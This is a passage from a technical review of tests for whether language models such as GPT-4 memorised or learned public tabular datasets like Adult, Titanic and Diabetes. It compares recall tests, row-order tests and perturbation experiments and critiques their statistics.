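| Spaceship Titanic | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

Both models also passed the header test on the first six datasets, all public before 2021, and failed it on FICO and Spaceship Titanic. GPT-4 could write out the rest of the Iris file when given only the first few rows.

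The other three explanations cannot account for the Titanic and Diabetes results. Learning how age, class and survival were related on the Titanic would not enable a model to name the passenger in a given row. The evidence for Wine is nearly as clear. The Iris rows are easier to guess, but GPT-4 got 92% of them right, and it got the first token right 96% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

The Diabetes results also depend heavily on the test. GPT-3.5 supplied 95% of the family-history scores but only 7% of the rows. A researcher who had run only the row completion test might have concluded that the model had stored a small part of the file. The difference probably comes from the prompts. The feature test gives the model the other eight values in the row, which identify the patient, while the row test requires it to recall which patient comes next and then get all nine values right.

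On Adult, the models knew only the first rows, which notebooks often print. Bordt and colleagues support that explanation by noting that a web search for a dataset's opening rows often finds them, whereas a search for random rows does not. GPT-4's wrong answers also fit this explanation. In one published run of the weight test, it repeatedly answered 234721 and 209642, the weights of the fourth and eighth people in the file.

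The zeros don't rule out some memory of other rows. A model that could supply 1.2% of the weights, or about 390 in the training part, would still score 0 out of 250 one time in twenty. The first token test is weaker. GPT-4 got 68 of 250 first tokens right on Adult (27%), against a baseline of 26%. With 250 questions, a model would need to have memorised about 6% of the rows to have an even chance of beating the baseline by a statistically significant margin. On Diabetes, GPT-4 clearly beat the baseline, with 38% against 25%. GPT-3.5 got only 17% there, although it could supply nearly all the family-history scores.

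A few successes need not be evidence of memory. One of the FICO rows that a model completed was just −9 repeated, and many other rows in the file are identical. Such rows may also explain the 14 correct values in GPT-4's feature test, because a missing value is easy to guess when every other value in the row is −9. The 14 values make up 5.6% of the answers, which matches the share of duplicate rows in FICO.

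### Later models

In the same paper, Bordt and colleagues ran the header and row completion tests on five open models, from OLMo (7 billion parameters) to Llama 3.1 (405 billion). Four of the five reproduced the opening rows of Adult and of Diabetes, but none of them completed random rows of either. All five completed random rows of Iris. Only Gemma 2 (27 billion) gave clear evidence of having stored random rows of Titanic, so the amount a model stores does not depend on its size alone. GPT-4's recall of whole files was therefore unusual even among large models of its time.

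Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025), in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and small versions of Llama 3.1. They wrote nine tests and a program to score the answers. Closed models generally passed more tests than open ones, and newer versions of a model usually passed more than older ones. But the overall score combines tests of memory with tests of knowledge, such as listing a dataset's columns, and most models did better on the knowledge tests.

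The scoring program also counts weak evidence of memory as a pass. A model needs to succeed only once to pass a test, and one test removes only the last three values of a row, which in Adult are the working hours, the country and the income. A program that always answered `40`, `United-States` and `<=50K` would sometimes get all three right. The results on Titanic are more convincing because the names are hard to guess.

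Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the original four tests on six open models, from Mistral 7B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On Adult, every model scored 0 out of 250 for rows and 0 out of 250 for weights. On Titanic, no model completed more than 12 of 250 rows. The counts for Iris were much less uniform:

| Model | Random rows of Iris completed |
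|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 182 of 250 |
| Qwen 7B | 109 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 52 of 250 |
| GPT-OSS | 48 of 250 |
| Llama 8B | 5 of 250 |
| Qwen 14B | 1 of 250 |

Qwen 14B did far worse than both the smaller and the larger Qwen model, which is hard to explain by memory. The models may have differed in how well they followed the prompt. Every model also scored 0 out of 250 on the first token test for every dataset, which suggests faulty scoring. Qwen 32B cannot have reproduced 182 complete rows of Iris without getting some first tokens right, and on Adult, always answering with the most common first token would have been right about 65 times. Some of the other zeros may therefore come from the way the program read the answers. GPT-OSS scored 0 out of 0 on Adult's header test, so there was apparently nothing to score.

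Silvestri and colleagues argue that recall tests are too coarse, and their own multiple-choice tests showed signs that every model they assessed had been exposed to the Adult dataset. Their criticism that recall tests have low power is fair even if some of the counts are wrong.

Other users of the package have read too much into a positive result. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes a run on GPT-4o with a heart disease dataset. GPT-4o listed the correct column names and wrote realistic rows with valid entries in columns such as `RestingECG`. The study treats this as memorisation, but by the definitions of Bordt and colleagues it is knowledge of the dataset. The rows would be evidence that the model had stored the data only if they matched real patients' records in the file.

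The same tests gave similar results for a 2026 model as for GPT-4. *CoRTeC* (2026), a paper on generating artificial tables, tested Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning turned off. Given the column names and the first characters of row 1, the model reproduced rows 2 to 25 of Adult exactly, including the weights. Elsewhere in the file, it completed none of 25 rows and none of 25 weights, and it got 8 of 25 first tokens right against a baseline of 7. Zero out of 25 is compatible with the model remembering up to about 11% of the weights.

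In the *CoRTeC* run, Gemini also predicted each of Adult's easier, categorical columns from the rest of the row. It did better than a program that always gave the most common value, but no better, within the margin of error, than a gradient-boosted classifier trained on the other columns. Its correct answers on these columns are therefore no evidence that it remembers the people in the file.

### Refusals and judgement by hand

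A model can also fail a recall test because it declines to answer. On tests that Gemini 1.0 had passed, Gemini 1.5 often replied that it did not have enough information. Ronval and colleagues attribute this to new filters. If they are right, Gemini 1.5 may have stored as much as its predecessor, and the lower scores reflect what Google allowed it to write. Gemma 2 failed one test by writing computer code instead of an answer. Anyone running these tests should read the answers as well as the scores, and treat refusals as missing data.

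Even clear results require judgement, because no fixed number of correct rows establishes memorisation for every dataset. The PyPI page for `tabmemcheck`, *Testing Language Models for Memorization of Tabular Data*, discusses whether 3 correct rows out of 25 would be enough. The answer depends on how predictable the dataset is. A few correct rows of Diabetes would be fairly strong evidence, because each contains several partly random measurements, but a few correct rows of Iris could be luck.

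Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each result by hand, and their judgements are not always easy to follow. They marked GPT-3.5's 18 correct rows of Diabetes as ambiguous, although by the standard on PyPI so many exact rows should count as strong evidence of memorisation. Their verdict makes more sense if they were judging whether GPT-3.5 had stored the whole file, which is a separate question. A researcher could avoid this confusion by reporting, for each test, both the share of rows the model reproduced and the share a good predictor would have got right without memory.

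### Comparing row orders

Researchers who have access to a model's probabilities can test for exposure without asking it to recite anything. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that relies on the arbitrary order of the rows in many datasets. Such a dataset is exchangeable, meaning that any other order would have been just as likely. A model that has never seen the file may predict its rows very well, but it should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Training on the file raises the probability of the published order in particular.

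The simplest version of the test joins the rows into one long text and computes its probability under the model. It then shuffles the rows $m$ times and computes the probability of each shuffled text. Let $X$ be the file in its published order, $X_{\pi_i}$ the $i$-th shuffled version and $p_\theta$ the probability under the model. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : \log p_\theta(X_{\pi_i}) > \log p_\theta(X)\,\}}{m+1}$$

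The p-value's numerator is one more than the number of shuffled versions to which the model assigns a higher probability than the published one. If none of 100 shuffles is more probable, the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. If the dataset is exchangeable and the model has not seen it, a p-value this low occurs about one time in a hundred. The recall tests have no such guaranteed limit on false positives.

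The p-value can never be lower than $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would take an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore add a second version, which divides the file into $r$ blocks of consecutive rows and shuffles only within each block. For block $i$, it computes how much more probable the published order $S_i$ is than the average shuffled one:

$$s_i = \log p_\theta(S_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(S_{i,\pi_j})$$

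A t-test then checks whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero. This version assumes the rows are independent draws from the same distribution, and its p-values are accurate only when there are enough blocks.

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 items. They shuffled each set beforehand so that its order was arbitrary. The block version detected all seven sets inserted ten or more times, with p-values of $2 \times 10^{-11}$ or less. It missed all three sets inserted once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further runs with up to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four copies. Popular tables have far more than four copies online, although the rows are not always in the same order.

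Transfer, zero-shot prediction and knowledge of how the columns relate would not make a model favour one arbitrary order over another, so a positive result rules them out as the source of the preference. The result is evidence that the model trained on the file, but it does not show how the model fills in any particular cell. A model could remember something of the order of Adult's rows and still predict incomes from what it has learned about education and work.

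The test suits tables whose rows are in random order, as Adult's are. Titanic's passengers are numbered from 1 upwards and Iris's flowers are grouped by species, so a model may assign the published order a higher probability even if it has never seen the file. The block version also has a weakness that matters for Adult. If a model has memorised only the opening rows, one block has a large $s_i$ and the rest are near zero. The large value raises the average and the estimated spread together, so the t-statistic is about 1 however strong the memorisation is, which with 50 blocks gives a p-value of about 0.16. A researcher who suspects this kind of memorisation can apply the simple version to the first few dozen rows alone.

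Oren and colleagues also tested four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight popular benchmarks, and found little evidence of exposure. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which they regard as borderline because they had run so many tests. As a control, they used BioMedLM, which had trained only on biomedical papers and could not have seen the benchmarks. For 14 of the 57 exams in MMLU, the test gave a positive result for BioMedLM or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, so the order of the questions in those files was probably not arbitrary.

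*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, reports the opposite result. It ran the test on models with 7 billion parameters and found signs of exposure in all of them except the base version of Gemma, at a significance level of 0.001. It used different benchmarks, including XQuAD, a multilingual set of reading questions. If a file groups questions about the same passage, a model can assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen the file. The negative result for base Gemma counts against this explanation, but a control like BioMedLM would have been more convincing.

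The choice of test also depends on whether the model provides probabilities. Ronval and colleagues ruled out tests based on probabilities for their comparison because not all models provide them. If a model returns only text, a researcher has to ask it for rows.

### Whether one record was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to decide whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It is much harder than testing a whole file. The row-order test adds up small differences over hundreds of rows, and a single record offers only one. There is also no obvious baseline for comparison. A model may give a row a high probability because it trained on that row, or because the row describes a married man who works 40 hours a week, like thousands of others. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Duan and colleagues that questions whether such methods work on large language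 models at all. The prediction by Morris and colleagues about average items is another reason for doubt.

Tests on tables give similar results. Ronval and colleagues showed models 100 rows from each dataset, half of them original and half with one value replaced by another from the same column, and asked whether each row was original. Guessing would score 50%, and nearly all the open models scored between 45% and 53%. The exception was Gemma, which scored 17%, so far below chance that it probably gave many invalid answers. GPT-4o scored 60% and Gemini 1.5 scored 70%. In a similar test by Silvestri and colleagues, models had to pick the real row out of five, and only the larger ones did better than chance on Titanic.

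Even the 70% is not clear evidence of memory. Replacing one value at random sometimes produces a row that makes no sense, such as a husband recorded as female, and a model can reject such a row without having seen the original. A fairer test would use only replacements that are equally plausible given the rest of the row. In Adult, a researcher could do this by swapping the survey weights of two similar people.

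## Testing whether the model has learned how the columns relate

A model that cannot reproduce a file may still have learned how its columns relate. GPT-4 failed to supply the sampling weights of random people in the Adult dataset, but it may have learned from the file which jobs graduates hold and how many hours they work. Tests for this learned conditional structure check whether the model's answers follow the file's statistics, either one value at a time or in whole rows it generates, and don't require it to reproduce an exact row.

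### Conditional completion

In a conditional completion test, a researcher picks a random row, shows the model the first few values and asks for the next one. Bordt and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including solved examples from other datasets in the prompt. One prompt describes a widowed 51-year-old with some college education who works for a private employer, and the model continues with `Adm-clerical`, an office job.

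An answer is valid if some row in the file has the same opening values followed by that answer. Valid answers are harder to give for later columns. If the prompt contains only an age, almost any common type of employer is valid, because the file contains many people of each age. Once the prompt includes the weight, the third column, the opening values usually belong to one person, and only that person's value is valid.

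Bordt and colleagues compared the models with random draws from each column's marginal distribution, using eight columns from Adult and eight from FICO. On Adult, both models did at least as well as the random draws on every column and significantly better on some, including the education number. On FICO, they did well on some columns but significantly worse than the draws on others, such as one labelled "IB".

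The caption of their chart goes too far in treating a rate above the baseline as evidence that the model has memorised parts of the data. A model can beat random draws by knowing only each column's most common value, without using the other columns. In Adult, a random draw gets the income right with probability $0.76^2 + 0.24^2$, or about 64%, while always answering `<=50K` is right 76% of the time. Bordt and colleagues found that both models knew the most common values of many public datasets surprisingly well but rarely captured the finer details, so a model could realistically beat the draws this way.

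| Baseline | Accuracy on Adult's income | What a model needs to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the column | 64% | The column's most common value |
| Always the most common value | 76% | Some use of the other columns, learned from any source |
| Gradient-boosted tree trained on Adult | 87% | Memory of the row, or better prediction than the tree |

A score between 76% and 87% would show that the model uses the other columns, but not that it learned to do so from the Adult dataset.

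A score below the random draws is easier to interpret, because the draws use the true frequencies in the file, which a model not trained on the file would have to estimate. The result for "IB" suggests that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had not even learned which values are common in that column.

### Sampling whole rows

A researcher can also ask the model to invent whole rows. The prompt gives the dataset's name and column names, and shows sample rows only from other datasets. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a row of California Housing this way, it gave a longitude of −122.12, a latitude of 37.68 and the location `NEAR BAY`. The location matches the coordinates, which are just east of San Francisco Bay.

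The samples depend on the temperature $T$, which controls how random the model's choices are. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of choosing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At low temperatures, the samples from California Housing bunched around the most common values. As the temperature rose, they became more varied and more like the real data. At high temperatures, some fell outside the range of the real data.

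Bordt and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their numerical comparisons, which makes common values even more common in the samples. A model that gave `<=50K` a probability of 76% at temperature 1 would write it about 84% of the time at 0.7. A difference between the samples and the data is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the wrong frequencies. The averages were often close anyway. On Titanic, the mean age was 28.8 in the samples and 30.3 in the data.

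To test for relations between columns, Bordt and colleagues sampled 1,000 rows per dataset from the models and computed the Pearson correlation of each pair of columns, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. The correlations closely matched those in the real data for California Housing and Titanic, but not for FICO, even though both models knew FICO's column names and wrote correctly formatted rows. They judged the match by eye, and their second paper calls such checks heuristics.

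Matching correlations can have several causes. A program that drew rows at random from the real file would match every correlation without having learned anything, and Gorla and Puduppully suggest such resampling as a trivial baseline for table generators. General knowledge can also produce a match, even if the model has never seen California Housing. California runs from north-west to south-east, so its longitudes and latitudes are correlated, and districts with more households have more rooms and more people.

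Correlations also leave out much of the structure. They don't apply to categories unless someone turns these into numbers, and they can't reveal a pattern that involves three columns at once. The table generator in *Synthesis Without Training*, for example, relied on correlations between pairs of columns, and it came last on all four test datasets on a measure of how well the relations between columns are preserved. Yet it never broke a fixed rule between columns, such as the one that links each education label to its number. A model that always writes 13 after `Bachelors` may likewise know little about how education relates to income.

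### Copies and near-copies

Because copying also produces the right correlations, Bordt and colleagues checked how many sampled rows were copies and how many values each sampled row shared with the closest real row. The last column below follows from the two before it.

| Dataset | Model | Exact copies | Values shared with closest real row | The same, leaving out copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% | 7.8 of 9 | 6.5 |
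| Diabetes | GPT-4 | 53.3% | 7.3 of 9 | 5.4 |
| Adult | GPT-3.5 | 0.0% | 13.3 of 15 | 13.3 |
| Adult | GPT-4 | 11.4% | 13.7 of 15 | 13.5 |
| California Housing | GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 3.1 of 10 | 3.1 |
| California Housing | GPT-4 | 10.4% | 4.4 of 10 | 3.8 |

More than half the Diabetes samples are real patients' records, so realistic correlations in the samples aren't evidence that the model has learned how the columns relate. The other samples also share many values with real rows, but we can't tell how much of that overlap is due to memorisation without knowing how much real patients' rows resemble each other.

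The rows GPT-4 copies from Adult and California Housing are mostly the first ten of each file, repeated many times, so they add nothing to what the header test already showed.

Most of the overlap on Adult reflects how alike the real rows are, but GPT-3.5's samples are slightly closer to a real row than real rows are to each other (13.3 shared values against 12.7). Either partial memorisation or the sampling temperature could explain this difference. At temperature 0.7 the model produces common values more often, and rows made of common values tend to share more values with some real row. Sampling at temperature 1 would help distinguish these explanations.

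On California Housing, 99.53% of the individual values in GPT-3.5's samples occur in the file. For most columns this isn't surprising, because a plausible whole number will often occur somewhere among 20,640 rows. Median income is different, because the file gives it to as many as four decimals. Even if every sampled value not found in the file were an income, at least 95% of the sampled incomes would still occur there. There are 30,000 four-decimal numbers between 2 and 5 alone, so a model inventing incomes to that precision would produce far more that aren't in the file. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had memorised single values. The correlations show that it did not combine them at random, but it may have learned how the columns relate from somewhere other than this file.

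### Peculiar and ordinary columns

Bordt and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to complete every column well unless it has seen the dataset. Only the peculiar columns support this argument, so a researcher might as well test those alone.

Their main example is the education number, which is easier to infer than it looks. The first ten rows of Adult, which both models could continue from memory, pair `Bachelors` with 13, `HS-grad` with 9, `Masters` with 14, `11th` with 7 and `9th` with 5. A model that had seen only these rows could give the right number for anyone with one of these labels, and could infer that `10th` is 6. The numbers also follow the order of schooling, from `Preschool` at 1 to `Doctorate` at 16, so a model that can reason and can list the sixteen labels could work out most of the codes by sorting them. A correct education number is therefore weak evidence that a current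 model has learned from Adult's rows.

A code with no natural order makes a better test. In the FICO dataset, one column gives the number of months since a borrower's last late payment, and −7 means the borrower has never paid late. A model can't deduce this code, however much it knows about credit.

Ordinary columns raise the opposite question, of how well a model can do without the dataset. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested what models know about the US population. They asked, for instance, for the probability that a person of a given age has ever used marijuana, and compared the answers with large surveys, including a 2023 census survey of income, education and employment. Harder questions described people by two to five characteristics. The score is

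$$S = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D(\text{model})}{D(\text{baseline})}\right)$$

where $D$ is the average distance from the true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, the baseline is the better of two crude rules: 50% for everyone, or 0% or 100% for everyone, depending on which answer is more common overall.

On 63 of the harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored below 46 out of 100, the score of a program that predicts the overall average for everyone. Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero. If these models had learned so little about how ordinary characteristics relate, good completions of ordinary columns would be evidence after all that they had seen the dataset.

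But completing a value is easier than stating a probability. If 90% of some group earn at most $50,000 and the model estimates 60%, its probability is far off, but it will still fill in `<=50K` for everyone in the group, which is the best possible answer. The program that gives the average also had an advantage, because it took the average from the survey data. And GPT-4 predicted incomes in ACS Income nearly as well as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, although it showed no sign of having seen that dataset. It had twenty solved examples in the prompt, but the result suggests that models can complete at least some ordinary columns without having seen the dataset.

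To find out what a language model learned from Adult in particular, we need to compare it with a predictor trained on a similar dataset. A researcher could train a gradient-boosted tree on ACS Income and use it to fill in the matching columns of Adult. If the language model predicts occupation or working hours no better than the tree, transfer is enough to explain its answers. The tree would fail to predict the education number, because ACS Income records schooling in words.

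This comparison is also imperfect, because the tree's score is only a minimum for what transfer can achieve. Wages rose between 1994 and 2022, so the tree would misjudge who earned more than $50,000 in Adult. It would also have learned from a single related dataset, while a language model may have seen hundreds. A language model that beats the tree slightly may therefore just have seen more related data.

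### Filling gaps in tables

Filling in missing values, which statisticians call imputation, is a practical version of the same task. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with six other methods in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*. They asked Gemini to suggest 20 public datasets, reasoning that it would suggest ones it had probably seen in training. They also generated nine artificial datasets. They then deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of the values and gave the models blocks of up to 40 rows and 10 columns to complete.

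The table shows the lowest error from either Gemini 3.0 Flash or Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the lowest from any other method. Errors are given as a fraction of each column's range. The results for real data are at a 20% rate of missing values, while the results for artificial data combine all three rates.

| Which values are missing | Real data, language models | Real data, other methods | Artificial data, language models | Artificial data, other methods |
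|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 0.185 | 0.242 | 0.208 | 0.169 |
| Depends on another column | 0.196 | 0.283 | 0.239 | 0.160 |
| Mostly high ones | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.422 | 0.425 |

Mangussi and colleagues conclude that the language models do well on real data because of what they learned in training. This is probably right, but the experiment can't show what kind of learning it was. The artificial datasets were new to the models and their columns had no real-world meaning, so the models couldn't use memory, transfer or general knowledge. General knowledge could easily matter when high values are missing. A statistical method fitted to mostly low blood pressures will guess too low, while a language model that has learned the normal range can correct for this.

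Some details suggest that verbatim memory is not the main explanation. The language models never beat the other methods on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which are about as famous as Iris. Mangussi and colleagues suggest that the table's many columns, split over nine blocks, made the relations between them harder to follow. This difficulty would affect a model that infers values from context more than one that recalls them.

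The error measure also hides exact matches, the most useful evidence of recall, because a close guess scores almost as well as an exact value. *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that models may fill gaps with plausible but incorrect values, and many of these would score well here. Counting exact matches in columns with several decimals would show much better how much the models recalled.

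### Models as table generators

Developers also use language models to generate artificial tables, usually with some real rows in the prompt. If the model copies a row, the copy is hard to interpret, because the model may have taken it from the prompt rather than memorised it in training. *Risk In Context* (2025), a study of 35 tables, found that models working from example rows were among the generators most likely to leak information about those rows.

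Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, studied how much such examples teach a model about a dataset. They had two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, generate credit card transactions from a description of the columns and up to ten real rows. They also fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on part of the data. To compare the generated values with the real ones, they used the total variation distance,

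$$TVD(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

| Column | No examples | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Fine-tuned on 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Type of purchase | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| State | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
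| Occupation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

With ten examples in the prompt, the average distance for numerical columns fell from 0.49 to 0.22, but it barely changed for categorical columns. Pelusi and colleagues call this categorical prior lock-in. They argue that examples in the prompt cannot shift a model away from the frequencies it learned in training.

The most striking figure, for occupation, is weak evidence that the models' category frequencies are locked. The data contain 494 occupations, and the most common accounts for 0.75% of the rows. Ten examples can therefore cover at most 7.5% of the data, so a program that only repeated the occupations in its prompt would have a distance of at least 0.925. Gender is a fairer test, since ten rows are enough for a rough estimate of a split between two values. The examples did change Qwen2.5's gender frequencies, but in the wrong direction.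 The distance for states nearly halved, which doesn't fit the idea of a lock. The results do show that a few examples teach these two small models poorly how common each category is. Larger models with hundreds of examples might do better.

If a model reproduces the frequencies of a dataset's unusual categories after seeing only a few rows, it probably did not learn them from the prompt, so such a match is useful in tests of exposure. A match on one ordinary column is much weaker evidence. With no examples, Mistral matched the gender split almost perfectly (a distance of 0.002) and the transaction times even more closely (0.0005). Five examples raised the distance for the times to 0.20, and Pelusi and colleagues suspect that the model's default range had happened to coincide with the real one.

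Examples helped more with the relations between columns. The total error in Qwen2.5's correlations fell from 4.34 without examples to 2.26 with ten, and to 0.82 after fine-tuning on half the data. Researchers who want to know what a model learned in training should therefore keep the dataset's own rows out of the prompt.

Fine-tuning brought the generated rows slightly closer to real rows than real rows are to each other, at 0.87 times the distance with 10% of the data and 0.86 times with 50%. Pelusi and colleagues read any ratio below 1 as a sign of memorisation. But at most 0.1% of the generated rows were copies, and their sampling temperature of 0.8 also brings rows closer together by favouring common values. They could have separated the two effects by measuring the distance from the generated rows to the training rows and to the rows left out of training. If the model had memorised its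 training rows, only the distance to those rows should be unusually small.

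## Changing the data and watching the score

Researchers can find out what a model relies on by changing the data and seeing whether its score falls. They alter a table so that one possible way of getting the answers right no longer works, but keep the prediction problem the same. For example, replacing the names of Titanic passengers should lower the score of a model that predicts survival by recalling individual passengers, but not of one that uses age, sex and class.

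A fall in the score is informative only if the alteration does not make the problem itself harder, which a researcher can check by training an ordinary classifier on the altered table. The alteration must also interfere with only one of memorisation, transfer and learning, and several published tests fail this condition.

### Four formats of one table

In 2024 Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five old datasets and five new ones. They wrote each dataset in four formats, each building on the one before.

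The original format keeps the column names and values of the CSV file, and the prompt names the dataset. The perturbed format changes the numbers by about 1% and replaces names and ID numbers with ones that do not occur in the file. The task format changes the wording as well. `BMI` becomes `Body Mass Index`, numbers have two decimals, and the prompt asks for, say, the type of a wine without naming the dataset. The statistical format removes all meaning by renaming the columns X1, X2 and so on, turning categories into numbers, and giving every column a mean of zero and the same variance.

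The first flower in Iris measures 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 centimetres. These values become 5.2, 3.4, 1.3 and 0.2 in the perturbed format; 5.21, 3.43, 1.30 and 0.19 in the task format; and 2.65, −2.76, 4.69 and 4.33 in the statistical format. The perturbation is coarser here than in most datasets because the measurements have only one decimal place. The smallest possible change to 1.4 is 7%, and the petal width of 0.2 is unchanged.

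Every prompt contained twenty solved examples from the same dataset, drawn at random with the labels in their usual proportions. To check that the formats had not changed the problem, Bordt and colleagues trained logistic regression and a gradient-boosted tree on the data in each format. On the old datasets, accuracy varied between formats by at most one percentage point for logistic regression and two for the tree.

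### What GPT-4 lost

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent on nine of the ten datasets. The ICU task is to predict whether a patient is in intensive care. ACS Travel comes from the same 2022 survey as ACS Income.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (old) | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Adult (old) | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes (old) | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
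| Wine (old) | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris (old) | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| ACS Income (new) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| ICU (new) | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
| FICO (new) | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| ACS Travel (new) | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |

On Titanic, GPT-4's score fell 14 points when the names and digits changed. This is strong evidence that it remembered individual passengers, because the other three explanations still apply to the perturbed table. The table keeps the passengers' sex, class and approximate age, and the prompt still names the dataset. Names can carry some legitimate information, such as the title `Master` for a boy, but that is unlikely to account for all 14 points.

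The size of the fall gives a rough estimate of how often memory supplied the answer. Suppose the model recalls the label for a share $m$ of the original rows and predicts the rest as well as it predicts perturbed ones. Then

$$m = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{perturbed}}}{1 - A_{\text{perturbed}}} = \frac{0.96 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.78$$

where $A$ is the accuracy in each format. GPT-4 had reproduced 89% of random Titanic rows in full, so an estimate of 78% is plausible. It would be too low if the model still recognised some passengers after the changes. The estimate also does not identify the document that the model remembers. Lists of the Titanic's survivors appear in many places, although a model that can recite the file probably learned most of the labels there.

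Bordt and colleagues report an average loss of 6 points on the old datasets. This matches GPT-4's average loss from the original format to the task format, and half of that loss comes from Titanic. GPT-4 lost an average of 4 points on the other four old datasets, and GPT-3.5 lost an average of 3 across all five. Some of these differences come from very few rows, since 4 points on Iris is six flowers out of 150.

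The new datasets serve as a control. GPT-4's average score on the four in the table rose by about one point from the original format to the task format, so the new wording was not harder in general. This experiment used the version of GPT-4 with the December 2023 cut-off, whose training data could have included some of these datasets, but the recall tests found no trace of their rows.

The fall on Wine is harder to interpret. GPT-4 lost only one point when the digits changed but another eight when the wording did. It may have memorised the wines verbatim, recognised them despite the altered digits, and needed the dataset's name as a cue. Or it may have learned conditional structure from the dataset, namely how the chemical measurements relate to the type of wine, and had trouble applying it under new column names. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the task format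 changes the column names, the precision of the numbers and the prompt together.

When the statistical format removed the names and scales, GPT-4 lost about 15 points on average on the four new datasets. The loss suggests that GPT-4 had been using transfer or general knowledge, such as what people in a given occupation tend to earn, since memory of the rows is an unlikely cause with new datasets. Bordt and colleagues also conclude that the models rely on column names and the natural scale of the values. The exception was Spaceship Titanic, the tenth dataset, where the score didn't drop in the same way. The researchers attribute this to its fictional story and column names.

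On the old datasets, the change in score at the same step reflects anything the model knew about the subject, whether from the dataset or elsewhere. The twenty solved examples remain in the prompt throughout, so in-context learning accounts for most of what the models can still do in the statistical format.

### Memory that does not affect the score

The Diabetes dataset shows how much this kind of test can miss. The recall tests showed that GPT-4 had stored most of the file. Yet it predicted the diagnosis correctly for only 74% of patients, compared with 78% for logistic regression, and its accuracy fell by only one percentage point when the digits changed. The formula above would give an $m$ of about 4%.

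GPT-4 apparently made little use of the stored records when asked for a diagnosis. This may be partly because the prompt lists each value after its column name, as in `Glucose = 136.0`, instead of reproducing a line of the CSV file, and because a blood sugar level is a much weaker cue than a passenger's full name. A steady score is evidence that the model's predictions do not depend on memory, but the model may still have memorised the data.

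Gemma 2 gives a similar result for Titanic. It had also reproduced random rows of that file, but its accuracy fell only from 81% to 80% when the names and digits changed.

Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with the same prompts on Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion). Both lost about 3 points on the old datasets between the original and the task format, as GPT-3.5 had. However, some of this loss probably has little to do with memory of rows. Llama's accuracy on Adult fell from 78% to 72% when the wording changed, although no model in the paper had reproduced random rows of Adult. Llama may have learned the structure of the dataset under its usual labels. But it also lost 5 points at the same step on the access-restricted FICO data, so it may have found the new wording harder.

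### Multiple-choice questions about altered tables

Silvestri, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, used altered tables to test open models for contamination, asking about the features instead of the label. The 2026 revision extended the method to four variants of each table and three baselines. It also contains the recall tests in which these models mostly scored zero.

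They use "contamination" to cover descriptions and summaries of a dataset as well as its rows, so a model that had read only an article about the Adult dataset would count as contaminated.

A completion question hides about 20% of a row's feature columns (three in Adult, one in Iris), and the model has to choose the missing values from five options, one of them correct. In an existence question, the model sees five complete rows and has to pick the one that is in the dataset. The other four are copies of that row with some values replaced. For both kinds, Silvestri and colleagues favour rows with unusual combinations of values, because these are harder to guess from general patterns. They wrote 200 questions of each kind for every variant of a dataset.

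The real variant is the unaltered table. In the like variant, they draw every column independently from its marginal distribution. Each value is about as common as before, but the columns no longer have anything to do with each other. The swapped variant replaces every category in a column with another one from the same column, and turns numbers upside down:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x_{\max} - x + x_{\min}$$

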